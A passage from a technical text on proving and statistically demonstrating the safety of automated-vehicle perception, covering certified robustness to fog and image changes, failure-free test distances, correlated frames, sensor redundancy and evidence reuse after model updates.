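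With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The program has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If 299 noisy copies all receive the same answer, p is above 0.99 with 95% confidence. If 100,000 copies all agree, R rises only to about 1.0.

An 800 by 264 colour image contains 633,600 pixel values. Brightening all of them by one grey level moves the image by √633,600 / 255, or about 3.1. No person would notice this change, but it is more than five times the certified radius, which allows a uniform brightening of only 0.19 grey levels. A certified radius of 3.1 with the same p would require a σ of 1.34, so the typical noise would exceed the full range from black to white.

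A larger radius would also cover changes that matter. Suppose a distant pedestrian is 4 pixels wide and 10 tall and differs from the background by a quarter of the brightness range. Erasing the pedestrian changes 120 color values by 0.25 each, a distance of √120 × 0.25, or about 2.7. A radius large enough to include the invisible brightening would therefore guarantee that the model gives the same answer with and without the pedestrian. This is a road-scene example of the mismatch between pixel distance and meaning that Tramèr and colleagues described.

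Randomized smoothing certifies the vote over a network's predictions on noisy copies of a frame, not the network's prediction on the frame itself. A vehicle that relied on the certificate would therefore have to classify hundreds of copies of every frame.

### Brightness, blur and rotation

For a distractor such as a change in brightness, the input set should contain only the images that the change can produce. Suppose the toy detector's two neurons each take a different pixel as input, and x brightens or darkens both pixels together. The detector then always reports the pedestrian. If the set instead lets each pixel vary separately between −2 and 2, one can be dark while the other is bright, and the score can actually fall to −0.8. The property is therefore false for this larger set, so no verifier can prove it.

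*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) solves this by placing additional layers in front of the network. They compute the altered image from a parameter such as the brightness, so the verifier only has to consider a range of that parameter. How well this works depends on how each pixel responds:

| Change | Value of a pixel as the parameter varies | Difficulty |
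|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Rises in a straight line until it reaches black or white | Low |
| Contrast | Follows a curve, with limits at black and white | Moderate |
| Blur | A weighted average of neighbours whose weights follow curves | Moderate |
| Rotation | Comes from different original pixels at different angles | High |

Rotating an 800-pixel-wide image by one degree moves a pixel at its edge by seven pixels. To keep that movement below a tenth of a pixel within each range of angles, the verifier has to divide the interval of ±5 degrees into about 700 ranges and complete a separate proof for each.

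Robustness to camera movement is even harder to prove, because near objects shift more than distant ones. One set of problems in the 2026 competition tests whether a classifier recognises indoor objects when the camera moves slightly. The best verifiers proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the movements are only on the order of 0.00025 degrees or 0.01 millimetres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond.

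### Uniform fog and real fog

The simplest model of fog blends the image x with a fog colour A:

x′ = tx + (1 − t)A

At t = 1 the air is clear, and at t = 0 only the fog colour remains. For a given image, every possible foggy version x′ lies on a straight line, however many pixels the image has. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear along this line, so a verifier can check a small network at every point on it.

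Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, did this for two small networks that read German speed-limit signs from 32 by 32 pixel images. For each of 30 images, they used the verifier Marabou to find the smallest share of fog (1 − t) that changed the answer. They also found the smallest change that did so when every pixel value could vary separately. Three of the published results are:

| Image | Fog needed, network 1A | Fog needed, network 1B | Pixel change needed, 1A | Pixel change needed, 1B |
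|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 53% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 114 | 45% | 23% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 52 | 83% | 65% | 0.006 | 0.010 |

For images 4 and 52, network 1B is more robust to arbitrary pixel changes but less robust to fog. A developer who chose between the networks by their pixel certificates would therefore pick the one less robust to fog on these images. For all 30 images, simple testing at different fog strengths gave the same limits as the proof. The proof also rules out errors at strengths between the tested ones.

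The same study shows why a fog certificate needs a maximum fog strength. Two larger networks classified an image containing only fog colour as one particular speed limit. Fog had almost no effect on their classification of signs with that speed limit, because they gave the same answer when nothing was visible.

In real fog, t differs from pixel to pixel. In the physical model described earlier, t is e^(−βd), where β is the density of the fog and d is the distance to the surface shown at that pixel. No single t fits both a near pedestrian and a distant one, so a proof for every uniform t from 0 to 1 doesn't cover the real foggy image.

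If the fog were even and the tester knew every distance exactly, β would be the only parameter, and the verifier could divide its range into small steps. But distance maps contain errors. With a visibility of 100 metres, a 5% uncertainty in the distance to a surface at 40 metres means that t could range from 0.28 to 0.32. An 800 by 264 image has 211,200 such uncertainties, one for each pixel. The formula also leaves out patchy fog, glowing headlights and wet asphalt.

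### Image sets defined by a generator

A trained image generator can describe changes that have no known formula. The verifier treats the generator and the perception network as one network and considers a range of values for the generator's few inputs instead of for thousands of pixels. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses this approach, and the 2026 competition included a related set of problems with slanted handwritten digits. Six verifiers settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight.

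Another set of problems is closer to driving. A generator takes a chosen distance and four inputs that vary the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, but only five inputs. Of 21 cases, α,β-CROWN proved eight, found counterexamples for 12, and left one undecided.

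A counterexample from an image generator needs checking, because the image may not look like anything a camera could record. A proof about the generator's images doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce.

### Emergency braking in closed loop

These competition problems concern a network's output for a single image. Sasaki et al. (2026) contrast them with closed-loop problems.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified a simulated emergency brake in closed loop. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and another network chooses the braking force. A generator produces the images in place of a camera. The researchers divided the starting conditions, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000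 cells. In each cell, they looked for a collision and, if they found none, tried to prove that the car always stops in time.

| Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

An earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak left 3,868 of the greyscale cells undecided. Most of the collisions provide little evidence about perception, because the simulated car can slow by at most 7.93 m/s² and would hit the obstacle from about 32% of the starting conditions even with full braking from the start. The controller therefore fails in only a few cells where braking could have prevented the collision.

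In the colour version, the generator's only input besides the car's state is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof allows this height to change arbitrarily from one frame to the next, so it covers more variation than any real day would produce. It doesn't cover rain, other vehicles or shadows from trees.

The most accurate networks were also the hardest to verify. In about ten GPU-hours on the same system, the procedure verified 120 cells for a convolutional network with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, but only ten for a larger attention network with an error of 0.17 metres.

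All these guarantees apply to the generator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera. On simulated frames that the colour generator had not seen in training, its typical error was 12% of the brightness range, or about 30 grey levels. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that the generator doesn't have to match every pixel, as long as the controller responds to generated and real images in the same way. A tester can measure this by comparing the controller's commands for both at the same distance and speed, but this is still a test on a finite number of images.

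### Computation, description and coverage

Faster solvers help when a verifier runs out of time. The ACAS Xu problems, which concern small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, originally took seconds to days each, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

For another set of problems in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained a classifier to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 small, unselected test images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to two grey levels. The classifier was right on 83.5% of the unaltered images. For 66.0% of all images, the verifier proved that the classifier stays right under every allowed change. It ran out of time on 6.6%, so an infinitely fast solver could raise the proved share to at most 72.6%. Another 10.9% were classified correctly when unaltered but have counterexamples,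 so only a better classifier would help with them.

A solver can determine what a perception model does with every image in the set a formula defines, but not whether that set includes images of real fog. A developer has to establish that by measuring real fog and real cameras, and the answer will always depend on which conditions they measured.

Even with a perfect description of fog, a certificate for one recorded image covers only foggy versions of that image, and the next frame shows the street from a different position. If pixel values typically change by 5% of the brightness range between successive frames, the frames are about 40 units apart on the scale used for randomised smoothing, almost 70 times the certified radius of 0.58. A developer could therefore certify every recorded frame without covering any frame from a future drive. Certifying a random sample of frames would support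 a statistical estimate of how many future frames have the same property, but the estimate is only as good as the sample. Retraining the network also invalidates every certificate.

### Where proofs are useful

The problems of description and coverage largely disappear when a component has a few inputs with known limits. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a verifier can cover entire regions of possible encounters, not just the surroundings of recorded ones. Three verifiers solved all 12 problems in another set from the 2026 competition, which required properties to hold for every state of a control system with two to six state variables. In a vehicle, the functions that limit speed or trigger braking can be this small. A developer can prove, for instance, that the speed limit always drops within half a second after a monitor reports a blocked view, but still has to test whether the monitor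 detects the blocked view.

A detection head on top of a fixed encoder is another candidate for formal verification. The tester can measure how far shadows move the encoder's features and prove that the head gives the same answer anywhere within that range. During driving, a simple program can detect when the features leave the verified range, for example because of a new kind of shadow, and the proof no longer applies.

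The most useful proofs for driving may be those that leave out the images. Engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the perception error stays within an assumed limit, called a perception-error contract. In the pedestrian example, the contract could be that the reported distance never exceeds the true distance by more than two metres and that the detector never loses the pedestrian for more than 0.2 seconds.

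Suppose the vehicle brakes as soon as the reported distance falls to D. At 50 km/h on a wet road, it needs 24.6 metres to brake and travels 6.9 metres during the half-second delay. A gap in detection can cost another 2.8 metres, and the distance error two more. The vehicle stops in time if

D ≥ 24.6 + 6.9 + 2.8 + 2.0 = 36.3 metres

The detector in the example has to work from 40 metres, so a threshold of 37 metres satisfies the condition. The proof is valid for any encoder, including a retrained one, provided the friction, the delay and the contract hold. If perception breaks the contract in at most one approach in 10,000, missed or late detections can cause collisions no more often than that with the same friction and delay. That rate has to come from tests of the real perception system, because the proof can't establish it.

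## What statistical evidence can show

A tester may want to show that perception violates its contract in at most one approach in 10,000. Often the tester will have seen no violations, and has to work out how high the true rate could still be.

### The limit after failure-free tests

Suppose every trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If a value of p makes this chance smaller than 5%, the tester can reject that value with 95% confidence. The upper limit is the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

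(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Supporting the contract therefore takes about 30,000 approaches without a breach. The retrained network's 12 successful runs in the Volkswagen support much less. Since 1 − 0.05^(1/12) is 0.22, the network could still fail in 22% of such runs. (With so few trials, the approximation 3/n is a little too high, at 25%.)

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to deaths. US traffic in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. At the 2023 rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, cited in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), the distance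 would be 238 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate, with about 96 deaths.

Waymo had reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by 2026, so a large fleet can now cover distances of this order. But a developer has to deploy the fleet before it can collect these miles, and the software changes during that time.

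ISO 21448 uses the same formula in an example that sets the test distance for an emergency brake. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, note that the example uses a confidence of only 67%. Raising it to 95% makes the required distance 2.7 times as long. They also warn against extending a test after a failure. With one death, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, so the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 435 million. A developer can plan for one death from the start and drive the longer distance. But if the developer plans for none and extends the test only after a death, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

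### Why video frames are not separate trials

A car at 50 km/h with a 30-frame-per-second camera moves 46 centimetres between frames. On an approach from 40 metres to 5 metres, the camera records about 75 frames of the same pedestrian in the same coat and light. Forty such approaches give 3,000 frames. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them, the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate seems to be 0.1%.

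Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians for the whole approach because of their clothes, and finds all others in every frame. A test with 40 pedestrians has a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of including none of the people it misses. A tester who counts frames would then put the upper limit on the miss rate at 0.1%, although the true rate is 5%. Counting approaches gives an upper limit of 7%, which is correct.

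Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe such clusters with an additional quantity, the probability Λ that a failure follows directly after a failure. Failures then come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − Λ). Under this model, the upper limit for failure-free testing becomes roughly

3 / (n(1 − Λ))

If Λ, the probability that a failure continues into the next frame, is 0.99, a failure lasts 100 frames on average, and 30,000 faultless frames provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent ones. The tester can't estimate Λ from a test without failures, so they have to get the value from another source.

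Spacing the frames farther apart reduces the correlation between them, but how far is enough is unclear. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that taking one frame every 1 to 10 metres of driving removes most of the correlation, and call this an ad hoc choice. Even with this assumption, they calculate that direct evidence of better-than-human perception would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Ten metres may also be too short, because a pedestrian wears the same coat for the car's whole approach and wet weather can last all evening.

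The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed, and proposes counting only errors that could lead to a safety incident. Needless braking is harder to classify because, when a vehicle brakes and nothing happens, the tester needs a model to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add that logs should separate false alarms from misses. They show that if a log records only "failure", an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to interpret the data cautiously.

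### Exposure and rare conditions

An overall failure rate can hide a dangerous condition. It is a sum over conditions c:

failure rate = Σ_c e_c f_c

Here e_c is the exposure, the share of driving in which the condition occurs, and f_c is the failure rate in that condition.

Suppose a fleet drives 3 million kilometres without a perception failure, and 0.1% of that distance is in fog. If each kilometre is treated as an independent trial, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is one per million kilometres. But the fleet drove only 3,000 kilometres in fog, so the limit for fog is 3/3,000, or one failure per 1,000 kilometres. The encoder could fail that often in fog without exceeding the overall limit, since 0.001 × 1/1,000 is one in a million. It could then fail on average once every 20,000 kilometres for a commuter who does 5% of their driving in fog because they live in a valley.

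Lowering the fog limit to one failure per 10,000 kilometres requires 30,000 kilometres in fog, which would take 30 million kilometres of ordinary driving. A developer who sends cars out whenever fog is forecast can collect the data far sooner, but then has to weight the results by fog's share of ordinary driving, which is 0.001. If the encoder fails six times in these additional 30,000 kilometres and never in the original 3 million, the raw rate is one failure per 505,000 kilometres. After weighting, fog contributes 0.001 × 6/30,000, or one failure per 5 million kilometres.

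An error in the exposure changes the result in proportion. If fog is twice as common as the developer assumed, its contribution to the failure rate doubles. The uncertainty of the exposure estimate therefore has to enter the limit. Betschinske and colleagues explain that if one factor holds with confidence 1 − α₁ and the other with 1 − α₂, their product holds with confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). For 95% overall, the tester can use 97.5% for each:

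| Quantity | Observation | Simple value | Upper limit at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to fog | 10 of 10,000 randomly chosen kilometres | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| Failure rate in fog | None in 30,000 km | 1 in 10,000 km (the 3/n limit) | 1 in 8,100 km |
| Contribution of fog | Product of the two | 1 in 10 million km | 1 in 4.4 million km |

Multiplying the simple values would make the limit less than half as high as it should be.

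Driving conditions can also depend on one another. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. If children cross the road in 1% of kilometres and fog covers 0.1%, multiplying the two rates gives one foggy crossing per 100,000 kilometres. But if fog gathers on autumn mornings when children walk to school, and they cross in 5% of foggy kilometres, the true rate is one per 20,000 kilometres. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore estimates performance separately for each situation and updates its confidence as evidence arrives.

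A developer can also count events that are more frequent than harm, such as needless braking. If 1% of needless braking leads to a collision, and the developer accepts one such collision per 10 million kilometres, the vehicle may brake needlessly once per 100,000 kilometres. Showing this takes 300,000 kilometres without needless braking, instead of 30 million without a collision. The developer also needs evidence for the 1%, which may not hold where the braking occurs. For example, if shadows trigger braking mainly on busy motorways, another car will be close behind more often than average, and a collision may be more likely.

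### Rare failures in simulation

A simulator can replace some of the driving if the tester makes dangerous scenes more common than they are on the road. As in the earlier example of a new city, importance sampling then corrects for the difference. It gives each run the weight r(x)/s(x), where r(x) is the frequency of scene x on the road and s(x) is its frequency in the simulation. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased, whereas direct sampling needs about 1/p runs to see a single event of probability p. If one scene in a million leads to a failure, estimating that probability to within about 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100 million ordinary runs. If the tester chooses s(x) so that 10% of runs fail and each failing run has a weight of 1/100,000, then 1,000 runs give the same precision.

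The tester usually doesn't know in advance which scenes are dangerous. Adaptive methods such as the cross-entropy method search for them by running a first batch of scenes, keeping those that came closest to a failure, sampling more like them and repeating. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have used such methods to test end-to-end systems. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches among the inputs of a generative model and applies this approach to simulated car racing and to aircraft that must avoid the ground.

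That paper also warns that importance sampling can fail when the sampled scenes do not cover the relevant ones. Suppose fog causes one failure per million scenes and low sun causes five. If the search finds the fog failures first and concentrates on them, the estimate may be one per million with a small margin of error, when the true rate is six. Drawing a tenth of the runs from ordinary driving limits every weight to ten or less, but 100 ordinary runs would almost never include a low-sun failure.

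*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error stays within a stated bound, with a stated confidence, after a finite number of runs. Such a guarantee covers sampling error but not the difference between simulated and real sensor data, which is often the larger problem for a perception encoder. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that used importance sampling to shorten road tests with real vehicles.

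### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics about unusually large or small values, uses them to estimate how often a crash would occur. The analyst chooses a measure such as time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if they kept their course and speed. For every encounter below a threshold of, say, one second, the analyst records the shortfall y and fits the formula

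P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ describes how quickly the extreme cases thin out. A crash is a shortfall of the full second.

The estimate depends heavily on ξ. In this illustration, encounters below one second occur once per 1,000 kilometres and σ is 0.1 seconds:

| Value of ξ | Estimated crash rate |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 in about 1 billion km |
| 0 (the formula becomes e^(−y/σ)) | 1 in 22 million km |
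| 0.1 | 1 in about 1 million km |

A thousand kilometres of driving would give one such encounter, so the analyst needs a long record to tell these values of ξ apart.

Betschinske and colleagues consider the approach promising. They describe work by Åsljung and colleagues in which the estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a failure-free test, though the results depended on the chosen measure. Recent studies have applied the method to data from automated vehicles. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues estimated crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025, and added near misses with roadside structures in 2026. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used Waymo sensor data. It had no crashes to compare its estimates with, so it compared predicted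 and observed near misses, and its model underestimated the less severe ones.

For perception, a more basic weakness of the method is its assumption that near misses and crashes come from the same process. A vehicle that detects a pedestrian late may brake late and produce a near miss, but one that never detects the pedestrian doesn't brake at all. Thousands of well-handled encounters are little help in estimating how often a vehicle misses a pedestrian entirely. If the analyst takes the distances from the vehicle's own object list, the undetected pedestrian won't appear in the data either.

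A measure closer to the perception error can avoid part of this problem. Schrimpf and colleagues proposed measuring how close an incorrect reaction came to triggering the emergency brake. The analyst could then extrapolate from shadows that almost cause braking to shadows that do.

### Starting from prior knowledge

The result of a failure-free test does not by itself account for what the developer knew beforehand. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that the test results then update. When no failures occur, the choice of prior strongly affects the result. With a flat prior, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n failure-free kilometres is 3/n. With Jeffreys' prior, another common choice that statisticians usually regard as uninformative, it is 1.9/n. The developer could therefore cut the required distance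 by more than a third by switching priors, without any new evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior unless a standard method for including earlier knowledge becomes available.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering target ε. They then consider every prior that fits this statement and use the one that gives the least favourable result. For a failure-free test, this worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the claimed limit p. To reach 95% confidence in p, the required distance is approximately

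n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The factor 19 is 0.95/0.05. For RAND's claim about deaths and a target 100 times better than human drivers, the formula gives:

| Confidence before testing that the target is met | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand needs a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, while a doubtful one needs far more than the full amount. The last row shows how heavily the result depends on the prior. Someone already 95% sure that the vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver needs no further evidence that it is as safe as one.

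Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This works only if the subsystem doesn't depend on the encoder. If an emergency brake uses the encoder's object list, it will also fail when the encoder misses a pedestrian.

### Combining sensors

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and the vehicle brakes if either detects the person. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Under that assumption, a tester could show this combined rate with roughly 30,000 failure-free encounters per sensor instead of 300 million for the pair. However, a false alarm from either system can also make the vehicle brake.

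Heavy rain breaks the multiplication. In this example, it is present in 1% of encounters, and the two sensors fail independently of each other in any given weather:

| | Heavy rain | Other weather | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Camera misses | 10% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Lidar misses | 10% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Both miss | 1% | 0.000001% | 0.01% |

Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.00012%, or one failure in about 830,000 encounters. The true figure is one in 10,000, because almost all the joint failures happen in the rain. The tester has to multiply the rates within each condition and then weight the results by exposure. Even this result is too low if "heavy rain" covers a wide range, since the heaviest rain in the range affects both sensors most.

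The effect of dependence on two equally good systems follows from a formula that Gottschalk and colleagues derive:

p_system ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is the failure probability of each system and ρ is the correlation between their failures. In the rain example, a ρ of 0.09 makes joint failures 83 times as frequent as they would be if the systems failed independently. In the researchers' best case, independence would reduce the number of labelled frames from 1.5 trillion to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion.

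Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations when they trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or everyday objects. Pairs trained on the same images had error correlations between 0.71 and 0.74, and pairs trained on separate images between 0.57 and 0.66. Changing the network's architecture made almost no difference. Using different views of three-dimensional digits as stand-ins for different sensors lowered the correlation, but not enough for the full benefit of redundancy. These are toy tasks, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit, so their errors may be less correlated. But the developer would have to demonstrate this, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that doing so takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

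Real sensors share causes of failure. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, recorded a test vehicle with radar, lidar and camera in controlled rain and fog, and note that all three can perform worse in bad weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes causes unrelated to weather. A software delay can corrupt data before the system combines it, and a calibration fault can put objects in the wrong place while each sensor still appears to work normally. Independent failures are more plausible in direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances.

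### Triggering conditions nobody has seen

The sum over conditions includes only those on the developer's list. For the unknown hazardous scenarios, which ISO 21448 asks developers to address separately, the Good–Turing estimate offers a rough answer. Named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, it estimates the probability that the next observation belongs to a category not seen before:

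P(new) ≈ N₁/N

N is the number of observations, and N₁ is the number of categories that occurred exactly once. This works because an observation removed at random would be new to the remaining data only if its category occurred once, and the chance of picking such an observation is N₁/N.

Suppose a fleet records 2,000 perception failures in 10 million kilometres, and analysts assign each to a triggering condition. If 40 of those conditions appear only once, about 2% of future failures (40 of 2,000) should come from conditions not yet on the list. That is about one failure from an unlisted condition every 250,000 kilometres. The estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same places and weather, and it does not measure how serious the new failures would be.

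It also depends on how analysts draw the categories. For the same 2,000 failures, they might get:

| Categories | Conditions seen once | Estimated share of new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, such as "glare" | 4 | 0.2% |
| Medium, such as "low sun on a wet road" | 40 | 2% |
| Narrow, such as "brake lights on wet lane markings at dusk" | 600 | 30% |

The vehicle is equally safe in all three rows. A developer can lower the estimate just by merging categories, so the analysts should settle the categories before examining the failures. A category is too broad if no single repair would remove all its failures. This is hard to judge for a learned encoder because some of its triggers have no name.

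The estimate can also show that the search is far from finished. If 10,000 different triggers each cause one failure per 100 million kilometres, together they cause one failure per 10,000 kilometres. After a million kilometres, the fleet will have had about 100 failures, almost all with different triggers, so N₁/N will be close to 1. Repairing every trigger found would reduce the failure rate by only 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that such a heavy tail of rare hazards could make it too expensive to find enough of the unknown ones, even if the vehicle handles all the known ones.

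### After a model update

Every limit so far applies to one version of the software in one environment. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that RAND's argument assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. One of these assumptions fails whenever the encoder is retrained or the vehicle drives in a new season or city.

Throwing away all earlier evidence would be wasteful, and keeping all of it would assume that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculate what lies between. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for RAND's claim under their strong prior. The distance that the new version must add depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse:

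| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the old version, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse. Even one percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles.

A change of season gives a similar result on a smaller scale. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. In their numerical example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios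 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, but only about 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect. Further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

A developer can learn more about a new version of an encoder by replaying recorded sensor data through it. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice and consider it a substitute for new road tests when only the software has changed and the developer has validated the replay. Old recordings don't show what a camera in a different position or with a higher resolution would have captured. Replay also has the limits of any open-loop test.

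How far the old version's failure limit applies to the new version depends on how much of the old driving the developer replays. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old rate plus the rate of failures introduced by the update. If the old version's limit is one failure per million kilometres and the developer replays 300,000 kilometres without finding a new failure, the update could still have introduced one per 100,000 kilometres. Replaying all 3 million kilometres without finding a new failure would restore the original limit for errors that show up in replay, provided the developer has not trained on those recordings. If the 3,000 kilometres in fog went into the new encoder's training data, the developer has to repeat the fog test with new recordings.

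## Deciding on release: operating limits, degradation detection and the safety case

Suppose a retrained encoder has driven 3,000 kilometres in fog without a failure. As in the earlier fog example, this supports a limit of one failure per 1,000 kilometres of fog. If the target is one per 10,000 kilometres, the encoder may be good enough, but the developer has not shown it. Besides collecting more foggy kilometres, the developer has five options, which apply equally to glare or dust:

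| Option | Intended effect | What the developer then has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the encoder | Fewer failures in fog | That the new encoder works, in fog and elsewhere |
| Add a sensor, such as radar | The radar reports a car that the camera misses | That the two rarely fail together in fog |
| Exclude fog from the ODD | The vehicle doesn't drive in fog | That the vehicle or its operator recognises fog in time |
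| Detect poor perception while driving | The vehicle slows, stops or warns a driver | That the detection works when the encoder fails |
| Accept the risk | None | That the remaining risk, stated as a number, is tolerable |

The last option needs a number to compare with. If fog is present in 0.1% of driving, as before, the fog limit amounts to one failure per million kilometres across all driving. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives one undesired event per million kilometres as an example limit for the whole function, so failures in fog alone could reach that limit.

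Hodge and colleagues also list the principles on which developers base such limits under ISO 21448. One is that a new system must be at least as safe as what it replaces. Another, positive risk balance, requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. A third requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that developers reduce it until any further reduction would cost far more than the benefit. These principles can lead to different decisions. A vehicle that is much safer than human drivers in clear weather but slightly worse in fog may have a positive risk balance. The third principle would still require the developer to make it drive more slowly in fog, because that costs little.

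### Excluding a condition from the ODD

Writing "no fog" into the ODD has an effect only if something stops the vehicle from driving in fog. A taxi operator can keep its fleet parked when fog is forecast. If this avoids 90% of the foggy kilometres, and the remaining fog is no worse, the limit in the example falls from one failure per million kilometres to one per 10 million. But the fog that a forecast misses may well be worse, such as a dense patch in a hollow that the vehicle enters at full speed.

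A vehicle can also misjudge boundaries on a map, although these look easier. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The vehicle is on a similar road beside the motorway, but it wrongly places itself on the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts and the car leaves its lane. A conventional analysis under ISO 26262 assigned no special safety requirements to this function, because the driver remains responsible for checking where it is used. The researchers' analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same error could cause severe injuries and required an assessment of the remaining risk. The driver is a weak safeguard because the car has just indicated that the road is suitable.

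The vehicle also has to detect every condition that its operating limits exclude. To exclude low sun on wet roads, it has to determine the sun's position and whether the road is wet. It can calculate the sun's position from the time, its own location and the direction of the road, but it has to measure the water.

### How a vehicle can notice degraded perception

For degradation detection, a component called the monitor detects during driving that perception has become unreliable and triggers a warning or a safe response. The monitor can use three kinds of signal.

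Image quality is the simplest thing to monitor. The monitor measures contrast, sharpness or the share of pixels at maximum brightness, and raises an alarm when a value crosses a threshold. It can also detect dirt on the lens, which stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves. These measures don't need an encoder, so they still work when the encoder fails. But they can't distinguish a foggy road from a plain grey wall, and a small water drop on the lens can hide a pedestrian while barely changing the average contrast.

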